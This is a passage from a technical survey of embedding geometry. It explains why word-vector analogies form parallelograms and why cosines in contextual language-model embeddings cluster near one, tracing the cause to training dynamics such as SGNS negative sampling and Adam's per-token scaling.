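Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a model of how text arises, in which word vectors are spread evenly over all directions. In this model, the dot product of two word vectors is close to the words' PMI, and the compression dampens deviations from the ratio condition. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that the leading eigenvalues of the PMI table would then all be equal, whereas in real text they vary widely. (Eigenvalues play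 the same role for a symmetric table as singular values do for any table.)

Two papers from 2019 tried to explain when vector differences represent relations without assuming that the vectors are evenly spread. Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst derived conditions for an exact parallelogram in an embedding that reproduces the PMI table without error. Opposite sides must have equal lengths, which depend on how often the words occur together and separately, and the four vectors must lie in a plane. Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales considered the plane requirement a strong assumption. Any parallelogram is flat, so the requirement assumes part of what the theory should explain.

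Allen and Hospedales based their account on paraphrase. Adding PMI rows corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and Mikolov and colleagues had already used a similar argument to explain why the sum of the vectors for *Russian* and *river* is close to *Volga River*. For Allen and Hospedales, the analogy holds if the same words are likely to appear near *king* and *woman* together as near *queen* and *man* together. Then king + woman = queen + man, apart from error terms. Some of these measure how imperfect the paraphrase is, and others measure the statistical dependence between the words in each pair.

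All three accounts attribute the parallelogram to co-occurrence statistics, but they rest on different assumptions. Levy and Goldberg assume that the ratios match for nearly every neighbour, Ethayarajh's group assumes that the four vectors lie in one plane, and Allen and Hospedales assume that their error terms are small or cancel. None of these accounts can be used to predict which relations word2vec will learn first, or how many dimensions it needs for each.

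### How word2vec-like models learn offsets

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer these questions for a simplified version of SGNS. They make four assumptions:

1. Each word has one vector, used both as word vector and as context vector.
2. A polynomial that is accurate for small dot products replaces the loss.
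3. Word pairs have weights that make every entry of the table count equally.
4. Training starts from very short vectors and takes infinitely small steps.

With these assumptions, and with W as the matrix whose rows are the word vectors, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of ‖WWᵀ − M‖². In the simplest weighting, M has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they were independent. For a pair that occurs together three times as often as it would by chance, M is 1 and PMI is 1.10. The two measures are close for most pairs, but M never goes below −2, while PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together.

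Training learns the eigenvectors of M one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The spread of the word vectors along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows from a small starting value s² to λ, in a time of about

(1/λ) log(λ/s²)

An eigenvector with half the eigenvalue therefore takes roughly twice as long to learn. Once the model has used up its dimensions, it stops learning. Stopping training early has the same effect as giving the model fewer dimensions.

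To check how well the simplified model matches the real one, Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. They used the standard analogy questions and the usual rule against input words:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model | 65.1% |
| Direct compression of M | 66.3% |
| Compression of PMI with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
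| Compression of PMI | 8.4% |

The simplified model also learned much the same principal components as word2vec, the first three of which concerned biography, government and geography. Its assumptions are thus close enough to word2vec to be useful, though the experiments didn't cover GloVe or larger models. PMI does badly because least squares mostly fits the extreme values of pairs that rarely or never occur together.

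For each relation, they then took about 30 word pairs, such as *went* and *going*, and computed the dot products between their offsets. This table of dot products would have a single nonzero eigenvalue if all the offsets were identical, and many of similar size if they were unrelated. The actual tables had one large eigenvalue, and the rest looked like those of random vectors. Each offset is thus a shared vector plus noise. The shared vector came mostly from a few eigenvectors of M, and for *went* and *going* many of these had to do with history or change over time.

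This picture explains why averaging ten examples helps. Suppose the noise in each offset is as long as the shared vector and unrelated to both that vector and the noise in other offsets. Two offsets then have a cosine of 0.5, which is at the limit for a correct answer without the rule. A single offset has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared vector, while the average of ten offsets has a cosine of 0.95 with it.

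More dimensions don't always make the offsets more consistent. A model first learns the eigenvectors that encode the relation, and later ones add mostly noise. In large models, the cosine between the predicted vector and the correct word falls sharply. Accuracy on the analogy test can stay high even as the parallelogram gets worse, because all the other words also move further away. For example, *Tokyo* may still be the closest word to Japan + Paris − France even when it's no longer close.

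### Words as lists of attributes

Karkada and colleagues take the table of co-occurrences as given. Korchinski and colleagues propose a reason why it has the right structure. In their model, each word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, each with the value +1 or −1. Every combination of attributes is a word, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of each attribute are equally common,

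P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = (1 + s₁αᵢ₁αⱼ₁) (1 + s₂αᵢ₂αⱼ₂) … (1 + s_d αᵢ_d αⱼ_d)

Here αᵢ₁ is the first attribute of word i, and s₁ is that attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. Words that share an attribute occur together more often than they would by chance, and words that differ in it occur together less often.

Suppose there are only two attributes, royalty with strength 0.64 and gender with strength 0.25. The following vectors, whose dot products reproduce the table of ratios exactly, show where parallelograms come from and what can break them:

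| | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.2 |

*King* and *queen* are the same point if we use only the first two coordinates. Adding the third makes the parallelogram exact. Adding the fourth distorts it so much that *king* is closer to the sum than *queen* is. The fourth coordinate comes from multiplying the two attributes, and the strengths make it the least important of the four, so a compressed embedding would drop it first.

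Taking the logarithm removes the problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The PMI table then has a separate term for each attribute and no products of attributes. It has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and all parallelograms are exact, whatever the strengths of the attributes. Under this model, vectors built from logarithms should therefore do better than vectors built from the ratios, and should stay good as the number of dimensions grows.

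Korchinski and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia vectors for 10,000 words. As predicted, accuracy on the standard questions was higher with logarithms and levelled off in high dimensions. Their logarithms worked where plain PMI failed in the other study, probably because they first added 0.01 to each ratio, which gives pairs that never occur together a value of −4.6 instead of minus infinity. The accuracies in the two papers aren't directly comparable, since Korchinski and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude input words.

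The model also explains an odd result from 2020, when Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed all direct co-occurrences of pairs such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman* from the training text and found that the analogies still worked. In the model, a word's gender affects how often it occurs with every other word, so the direct co-occurrences hardly matter. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table, and only 256 of those entries are for pairs that differ in gender alone. When Korchinski and colleagues set such entries to zero in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little.

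Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, but the model doesn't need them to. In a test with 12 attributes, the researchers kept a random 15% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise to the remaining entries. Accuracy was still excellent once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. Using far more dimensions eventually lowers accuracy, because the extra dimensions capture noise.

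The model explains how parallelograms can survive compression, noise and missing words, but it doesn't explain why language should satisfy the ratio condition. Its weak point is the assumption that attributes act independently, which makes the condition hold exactly before any noise is added. The paper notes that real language departs from the model because words such as *bank* have several meanings and some attributes form hierarchies.

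### Which relations have consistent offsets

Some relations can't be a constant offset in any embedding. Los Angeles and Sacramento are both in California, so if the same offset led from each city to its state, the two cities would have the same vector. The same goes for *cat* and *dog*, which are both animals. A symmetric relation such as "is the opposite of" fails too, because an offset that leads from *hot* to *cold* and also from *cold* to *hot* must be zero.

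In Linzen's five-word model, accuracy on the city-to-state questions was still 69%, but it fell to 17% when the questions were reversed. Reversing the capital-to-country questions lowered accuracy from 90% to 53%, although each capital belongs to one country, so part of the accuracy on even the best-scoring relation comes from neighbourhoods. Comparatives such as *worse* also scored well. The simpler methods did poorly on superlatives, which makes correct answers there better evidence of a shared offset. Currencies and adverbs such as *amazingly* scored poorly, and accuracy was as low as 13% for one relation.

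The size of the training window also affects how often an offset works. The offset from *decrease* to *decreases* worked 70% of the time with a window of two words on either side, and 44% with ten. The offset between cities and states worked 42% of the time with two words and 68% with ten. An offset can therefore be consistent in one embedding and unreliable in another trained on the same text.

People's judgements suggest similar limits. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested how well parallelograms predict human ratings of how similar two relations are. The predictions were better for some semantic relations than for others. Some of the failures came from the geometry itself, much as in Tversky's examples of similarity between single objects.

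Even when an offset completes analogies correctly, this does not prove that the relation is an offset, because other transformations can work about as well. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) replaced the added vector with a rotation learned for each relation. Rotations averaged 76% accuracy on its analogy task, compared with 78% for offsets and 80% for general linear maps.

A relation is most likely to have a consistent offset if it is one-to-one, changes a single attribute, and changes how often other words appear nearby by the same proportions in every pair. Masculine and feminine nouns come close to this, as do the degrees of an adjective. To show that a relation qualifies, a researcher should compare the offsets of many pairs directly and check that adding their average to a word's vector finds the related word more often than choosing the word's nearest neighbour does.

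## Why can unrelated words have a cosine close to one?

Unrelated words can have a cosine close to 1 when all the vectors in a space share a large component, which then accounts for most of the cosine. Such high cosines are unusual in static embeddings but normal inside language models, where two randomly chosen words often have a cosine above 0.9. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would rarely have a cosine as high as 0.15.

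An embedding space is isotropic if its vectors use all directions evenly, and anisotropic if they don't. Anisotropy takes two forms, which can occur separately or together. With a mean offset, the average vector lies far from the origin. With variance concentration, the vectors differ mostly along a few directions. The usual measure of anisotropy, the average cosine of random pairs, detects only a mean offset.

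### Mean offset

Let μ be the mean of all the vectors, and write two randomly chosen vectors as x = μ + a and y = μ + b. Their dot product is

x · y = μ · μ + μ · b + a · μ + a · b

The deviations a and b average zero and are independent of each other, so the last three terms average zero too. The average dot product is therefore m², where m is the length of μ. The average squared length of a vector is m² + s², where s² is the average squared distance from the mean. (*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) proves the same relation for each coordinate: the average square is the squared average plus the variance.) If all the vectors have roughly the same length, the average cosine is about

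m² / (m² + s²)

It is 0.5 when m and s are equal. In high dimensions the deviations are usually almost perpendicular to the mean, and the cosine of two particular words is then about

cos(x, y) = (m² + c s²) / (m² + s²)

where c is the cosine of a and b, the parts that distinguish the two words.

| m / s | Average cosine | Cosine of two words with opposite deviations (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
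| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If the mean is ten times as long as the typical deviation, the cosines of all word pairs fall between 0.98 and 1. Under these assumptions, the ranking of word pairs stays the same, because the cosine still rises with c. But a fixed threshold, such as treating words with a cosine above 0.8 as similar, would accept every pair.

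The cosine between a typical vector and the mean is m / √(m² + s²), which is the square root of the average cosine between pairs of vectors. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) derives this formula for a model of images and captions. If the average cosine is 0.9, a typical vector is about 18 degrees from the mean, which is why researchers often describe such embeddings as lying in a narrow cone.

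### Variance concentration

Now suppose the mean vector is zero. Half the words have 10 as their first coordinate and the other half have −10, while the remaining coordinates form a random part of length 1. Two words from the same half have a cosine between 0.98 and 1, and two words from different halves have one between −1 and −0.98. About half of all unrelated pairs therefore have a cosine close to 1, but the average over all pairs is about zero, as in an isotropic space.

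The average is in fact bound to be near zero whenever the mean is. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) gives a short proof. If K vectors add up to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length consists of the K squared lengths plus the dot products of all ordered pairs, so the dot products must cancel the squared lengths. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine of distinct pairs is then exactly

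−1 / (K − 1)

For 50,000 words, the average cosine after subtracting the mean is −0.00002, however the vectors are arranged. A value near zero therefore doesn't show whether the embeddings are isotropic. For this reason, the paper withdraws evidence that its authors gave in an earlier report.

### The average cosine in early language models

The average cosine became the standard measure after *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) applied it to BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier contextual model. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a set of similarity tests through each model and averaged the cosines between randomly chosen words in each layer. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last. Later layers of BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages, though BERT's peaked in its second-to-last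 layer. ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, was the only layer whose vectors did not lie in a narrow cone.

These averages matter for any comparison of cosines between layers. To see how much context changes a word's vector, Ethayarajh averaged the cosines between different occurrences of the same word. A result of 0.95 would suggest that context hardly matters if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the same result would mean that occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average, or baseline, from the measured cosine.

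Subtraction moves the baseline to zero but doesn't undo the compression. A cosine that is 0.05 above the baseline means more when the baseline is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. If a mean offset is the only problem, the formula above gives

c = (cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

so the two cases correspond to c = 0.5 and c = 0.1. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen models, also reports a normalisation that divides by 1 minus the baseline. Neither method helps with variance concentration, because the baseline is then already close to zero.

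### Rogue dimensions

In several transformers, a handful of the 768 coordinates produce nearly all of the average cosine between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call these coordinates rogue dimensions. They found them by splitting each cosine into one term per coordinate and averaging each term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation still explained without 1 coordinate | Variation still explained without 3 |
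|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

The third column can mislead on its own, because a mean offset always lies along a single direction, and any embedding could be rotated until one coordinate supplied the whole average cosine. Surprisingly, this direction nearly coincides with one of the trained model's coordinate axes, which fits the evidence that transformers have a privileged basis. In XLNet's last layer, for example, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08.

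The last two columns show whether the coordinates that contribute most also decide which pairs score highest, which is a more serious problem. A coordinate with a large but constant value raises all the cosines without much effect on their ranking, but one that varies widely from token to token can decide the ranking even if its average is zero. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs and squared their correlation with the original cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed from the other 767 coordinates explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original ones. Removing a single coordinate therefore almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar in that layer, while it changed almost nothing in word2vec and GloVe.

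Many rogue dimensions respond to things that have little to do with meaning, often taking extreme values for full stops or for the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the words were. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

The cosine could still be informative about a model if the model relied on the same coordinates. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. The coordinates that dominated the cosine had far less influence on the predictions than on the cosine. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them made almost no difference. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and zeroing a rogue dimension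 often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

### Standardising the coordinates

A simple remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, so none can dominate the cosine through its size.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation on four sets of human similarity ratings, including WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. They made one vector per word by averaging its contextual embeddings from 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation improved the correlation with the ratings in nearly every layer of every model, apart from BERT's early layers. The last layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did as well as the middle layers or better after standardisation.

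Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Those layers had both forms of anisotropy, and subtracting the mean removes only the offset. One to three coordinates still varied so much that they dominated the cosine.

Standardisation depends on the basis. It works on rogue dimensions because each lies along a single axis. A random rotation beforehand would spread the extreme variance over all the coordinates, giving them similar standard deviations, and dividing by these would achieve little. Other corrections don't depend on the basis in this way.

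Rogue dimensions also affected some of the conclusions from 2019. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates from each layer, the average cosine between random words never exceeded 0.25. With all coordinates included, occurrences of the same word in GPT-2's last layer had seemed no more alike than random words. Without those five, they were clearly more alike, which shows that the vectors still encoded the word's identity even though the cosine over all coordinates didn't reflect it.

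### Counting the dimensions in use

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy at all. In the mathematical definition they use, a distribution is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction, wherever its mean lies. Their score uses the variances λ₁ to λₙ along the principal components. It first estimates how many dimensions the vectors use evenly, with a formula that simplifies to

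k = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

and then rescales this number to run from 0 to 1:

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

If vectors in nine dimensions have equal variance in five of them and none in the other four, k is 5 and the score is 0.5. If vectors in two dimensions have variances of 75 and 1, k is 1.03, so they vary almost entirely along one direction.

The spread of cosines also depends on k. For vectors with zero mean and similar lengths, the cosine of a random pair has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. In an isotropic space, k equals n, so the standard deviation is about 1/√n. If k is only 4, it is about 0.5 even in a space with 768 axes, and unrelated words often have high cosines.

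Rudman and colleagues computed the score for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The score was below 0.18 in every layer of all four models, and GPT and GPT-2 used only about one dimension. It didn't fall significantly in later layers, so a growing mean offset is the more likely reason when the average cosine rises with depth.

They also found lower average cosines than earlier studies had, and attributed the difference to sampling noise because some of those studies used only 1,000 pairs. But the average of 1,000 independent cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so differences in the texts or in the choice of tokens more plausibly explain a large gap.

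IsoScore has the opposite blind spot to the average cosine. Vectors spread evenly around a mean that is ten times as long as their typical deviation get a perfect score of 1, though their average cosine is 0.99. Someone who wants to interpret cosines needs a measure of each form:

| Measure | Detects a mean offset | Detects variance concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random pairs | Yes | No |
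| Length of the mean divided by the average length | Yes | No |
| IsoScore | No | Yes |
| Number of principal components that hold 98% of the variance | No | Yes |

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both the average cosine and IsoScore. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) pairs the average cosine with the length ratio in the second row and describes the two as complementary. But for vectors of similar length, the average cosine is roughly the square of that ratio, so the ratio adds little information.

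### Clusters

The vectors in an embedding space can be spread unevenly across directions overall but fairly evenly within each region. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters in the embeddings of models such as BERT and argued that the vectors are isotropic within these clusters, despite the high cosines across the whole space. This would help explain why the models work so well even though most of their vectors seem so alike.

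Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, confirmed this only in part. They divided contextual embeddings into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean from its vectors, and measured how evenly the resulting vectors were spread across directions. For each of several unit vectors u, they summed exp(u · x) over all vectors x, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. A value of 1 means perfectly even. With 20 clusters, the value rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, but stayed at practically zero for GPT-2.

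Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the disagreement arose because Cai and colleagues relied on the cosine. In a plot of GPT-2's centred clusters, the vectors lay along a line. Random pairs then have an average cosine near zero even though the space is highly anisotropic, as in the example with coordinates of 10 and −10. Rajaee and Pilehvar's measure also has a weakness. It uses an exponential, so it changes when all the vectors become longer, even if the angles stay the same. GPT-2's vectors have some very large coordinates, so the model's extreme scores on this measure partly reflect the lengths of its vectors.

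Perfect isotropy isn't necessarily desirable. If the words for animals form one cluster and the words for vehicles another, the vectors have high variance along the line between the two centres. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus et al., 2024) shows that strict isotropy, as measured by IsoScore, is incompatible with clusters. An embedding can therefore be anisotropic partly because it separates kinds of words.

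### Current models

High average cosines remain common in contextual embeddings. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using the same sentences in ten languages. In the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, the average cosine of random pairs was between 0.86 and 0.99. But models with the same average could differ completely in how they distributed their variance:

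| Model | Average cosine | Components that hold 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT has a large mean offset, but its variance is spread over thousands of directions. Qwen3 has both forms of anisotropy: a large mean offset and variance concentrated in a few directions. Its cosines therefore mostly reflect two directions even after the mean is subtracted.

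Those two directions can leave out important information. In such layers, Holmström and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of the ten languages a vector came from. It did no better than chance when given only the main components, but was right 96% to 99% of the time when given only the remaining directions, which held about 2% of the variance.

Anisotropy does not necessarily harm the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the best at applying a task learned in English to other languages. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) tried to spread the embeddings of older transformers more evenly and found no consistent improvement in language understanding, translation or summarisation.

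The average cosine also depends on the model's architecture and on which of its vectors someone compares. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models with versions that another team had trained further so that each token could draw on later words as well as earlier ones. This change alone raised the average cosine of random words in every layer. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of comparing all the tokens with each other. Its final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. By the formula for a mean offset, the mean of these states is about 100 times as long as a typical deviation from it. When the researchers instead averaged the same model's output vectors over each sentence, the average cosine was only 0.453.

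The input tables of current models, which hold one static vector per token, look quite different. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared six of them. The last column gives the ratio of m to s that the formula implies:

| Model | Length of the mean vector | Average cosine | Implied m / s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
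| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Four of the six averages are lower than those of both word2vec and GloVe. Qwen3-32B's tokens start with an average cosine of 0.02, whereas contextual embeddings in the smaller Qwen3-8B reach 0.99.

A long mean vector raises the cosines only if it is long compared with the vectors' deviations from it. Shravan measures anisotropy by the length of the mean vector and concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the other models, excluding SmolLM2. The cosines don't support this, because the deviations in GPT-OSS-120B are about four times as long as the mean. SmolLM2's mean vector is only a tenth as long as GPT-OSS-120B's, but it is nearly as long as the typical deviation in SmolLM2, which therefore has by far the highest average cosine of the six models.

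## What makes embedding vectors point the same way?

The cause depends on the kind of embedding. In SGNS, the random words drawn during training push the word vectors to one side of the space and the context vectors to the other. In a language model's table of token vectors, the main cause appears to be the training algorithm Adam, because it magnifies the steps for rare tokens. Researchers still disagree about contextual embeddings. Some trace the shared direction to the way transformers combine information from different tokens, but others have found transformers whose embeddings don't have one.

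### Static vectors: the random words in SGNS

Early in SGNS training, all the vectors are short, so every dot product is near 0 and every estimated probability is near 0.5. The step for a word vector w, with real neighbour c and random words n₁ to nₖ, is then roughly

½η (c − n₁ − … − nₖ)

One context vector pulls w closer while k others push it away. Suppose the context vectors share a small component γ, as they will by chance. The real neighbour contributes γ and the random words contribute −kγ, so w moves by −½η(k − 1)γ, or −2ηγ with five random words. The context vectors likewise move away from any component the word vectors share. The two sets therefore drift apart, and the drift speeds up as their averages grow longer.

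The drift ends once the dot products have fallen far enough. The SGNS loss is lowest when w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, so two unrelated words, whose PMI is 0, should have a dot product of −log k, which is −1.6 for k = 5 random words and −2.7 for k = 15. Most word pairs are unrelated, so most word vectors need a negative dot product with most context vectors. A simple way to get this is for all word vectors to share one component and all context vectors to share its opposite.

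Mimno and Thompson found this arrangement in 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words from Wikipedia. They sampled 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and every one had a large positive dot product with the mean word vector. Almost all dot products between word and context vectors were negative. They varied the number of random words from 1 to 15 and trained ten models for each setting. The average dot product between the word vectors and their mean rose with the number of random words, and the random starting vectors made no visible difference. Wider windows left the pattern unchanged, and adding dimensions strengthened it only a little.

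They also measured how strongly real neighbours and random words act on a word once training has settled. For *Tuesday*, a real neighbour had an average weight of 0.693 and a random word 0.138, so five random words add up to 0.690 and balance the real neighbour almost exactly. The balance was much rougher for *the*, where a real neighbour averaged 0.581 and a random word 0.182, or 0.91 for five. Both random-word averages are close to the 1/6 (0.167) that the theory predicts for an unrelated word.

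GloVe vectors trained on the same text didn't separate this way. Their dot products with the mean depended on word frequency, and the context vectors lay on the same side as the word vectors. GloVe doesn't draw random words, and its loss includes a separate number for each word, which can absorb a constant so that the vectors don't have to. The difference also explains why GloVe's users can add a word's word and context vectors together, because the two are roughly noisy copies of each other. In SGNS, they would partly cancel.

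Mimno and Thompson's evidence that SGNS vectors lie in a narrow cone consists mostly of dot products, which also grow when vectors get longer. In Timkey and van Schijndel's study, the word2vec vectors have an average cosine of 0.13 and are typically about 69 degrees from their mean, too far to form a narrow cone. The shared component also matters little for similarity tests. Removing the negative coordinates hardly affected the SimLex-999 score and lowered the correlation with MEN, another set of human ratings, only from 0.556 to 0.542.

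### Token vectors: the common shift

A language model scores each token i as the possible next token by the dot product eᵢ · h. Here eᵢ is the token's output vector, and h is the hidden state, the contextual embedding that the last layer produces. The model turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

Many models use the same table of vectors for reading tokens and for scoring them, a practice called weight tying.

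In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) observed that training with weight tying, especially on large collections of text, drives most token vectors into a narrow cone. They called this representation degeneration and proposed a penalty on the cosines between token vectors, which improved results in language modelling and translation. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty.

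The usual explanation comes from the training step. If t is the correct next token and the loss is −log pₜ, one step of plain gradient descent adds

η (1 − pₜ) h to the correct token's vector, and −η pᵢ h to every other token's vector

A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every training step pushes its vector away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states share a component, these pushes accumulate in one direction. Daniel Biś, Maksim Podkorytov and Xiuwen Liu called this the "common enemy effect" in 2021. They also showed that the token vectors form a cone mostly because they are all shifted in the same direction. Subtracting the mean left the vectors almost perfectly isotropic.

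### Why the shift needs Adam

The common enemy effect can't move the mean on its own. As Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out, the steps for all the tokens add up to

η (1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − p_V) h = 0

because the probabilities of the V tokens sum to 1. The correct token's large step towards h exactly balances the many small steps away from it. Under plain gradient descent, the mean output vector therefore never moves, whatever the text. SGNS has no such balance, because it estimates a separate probability for each pair and k random words can outweigh one real neighbour.

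Adam upsets the balance because it divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this average during training and found that it was roughly proportional to the token's frequency, with a straight line explaining 85% of the variation. If one token is 10,000 times as rare as another, Adam therefore magnifies its steps about 100 times as much.

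For example, suppose that 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 make up 90% of the text, and that the untrained model gives every token the same probability. The pushes along the average hidden state, in arbitrary units, are then:

| | 1,000 common tokens | 49,000 rare tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Share of the predicted probability | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
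| Total push with plain gradient descent | +0.88 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Total push with Adam's rescaling | +29 | −616 | −587 |

The pushes on the rare tokens now dominate, and the mean moves away from the average hidden state.

Coupled Adam, the remedy that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose, replaces the separate running averages with their mean over the vocabulary. All the tokens' steps then have the same scaling and cancel again. They trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect and compared the cosines between token vectors with four sets of human ratings, including SimLex-999 and WordSim-353:

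| | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 125 to 760 million parameters: length of mean / average length | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters: length of mean / average length | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.52 to 0.55 | 0.66 to 0.67 |

With standard Adam, the smaller models' cosines got worse as training went on. In the 760-million-parameter model, the correlation fell from 0.14 after 5 billion tokens of text to 0.03 after 20 billion. A mean offset leaves the ranking of word pairs unchanged when all the vectors have similar lengths, so it shouldn't cause this decline by itself. But in these models, rare tokens had longer vectors than common ones, so the shared component probably made up a different fraction of each vector.

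Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested the theory directly by using plain gradient descent, with momentum, for the token vectors of the smallest model. The mean stayed close to the origin, as the theory predicts. The model predicted text slightly less well than with Coupled Adam.

Improving the cosines made little difference to how well the model predicted text. With Coupled Adam, the 2.6-billion-parameter model had a slightly higher loss than without it after 52 billion tokens (2.273 against 2.257) and almost the same loss after 210 billion (2.129 against 2.131). A model can therefore predict text about equally well whether or not the cosines between its token vectors are informative.

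A small offset remained, and it was largest in the longest run of the largest model. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but didn't test, that weight tying causes the offset, because a tied vector also receives gradients as an input, and those gradients needn't sum to zero.

The common shift arises because Adam scales different tokens' vectors by different amounts. The privileged basis in the residual stream, by contrast, probably arises because Adam scales each coordinate separately.

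### Centring the output vectors

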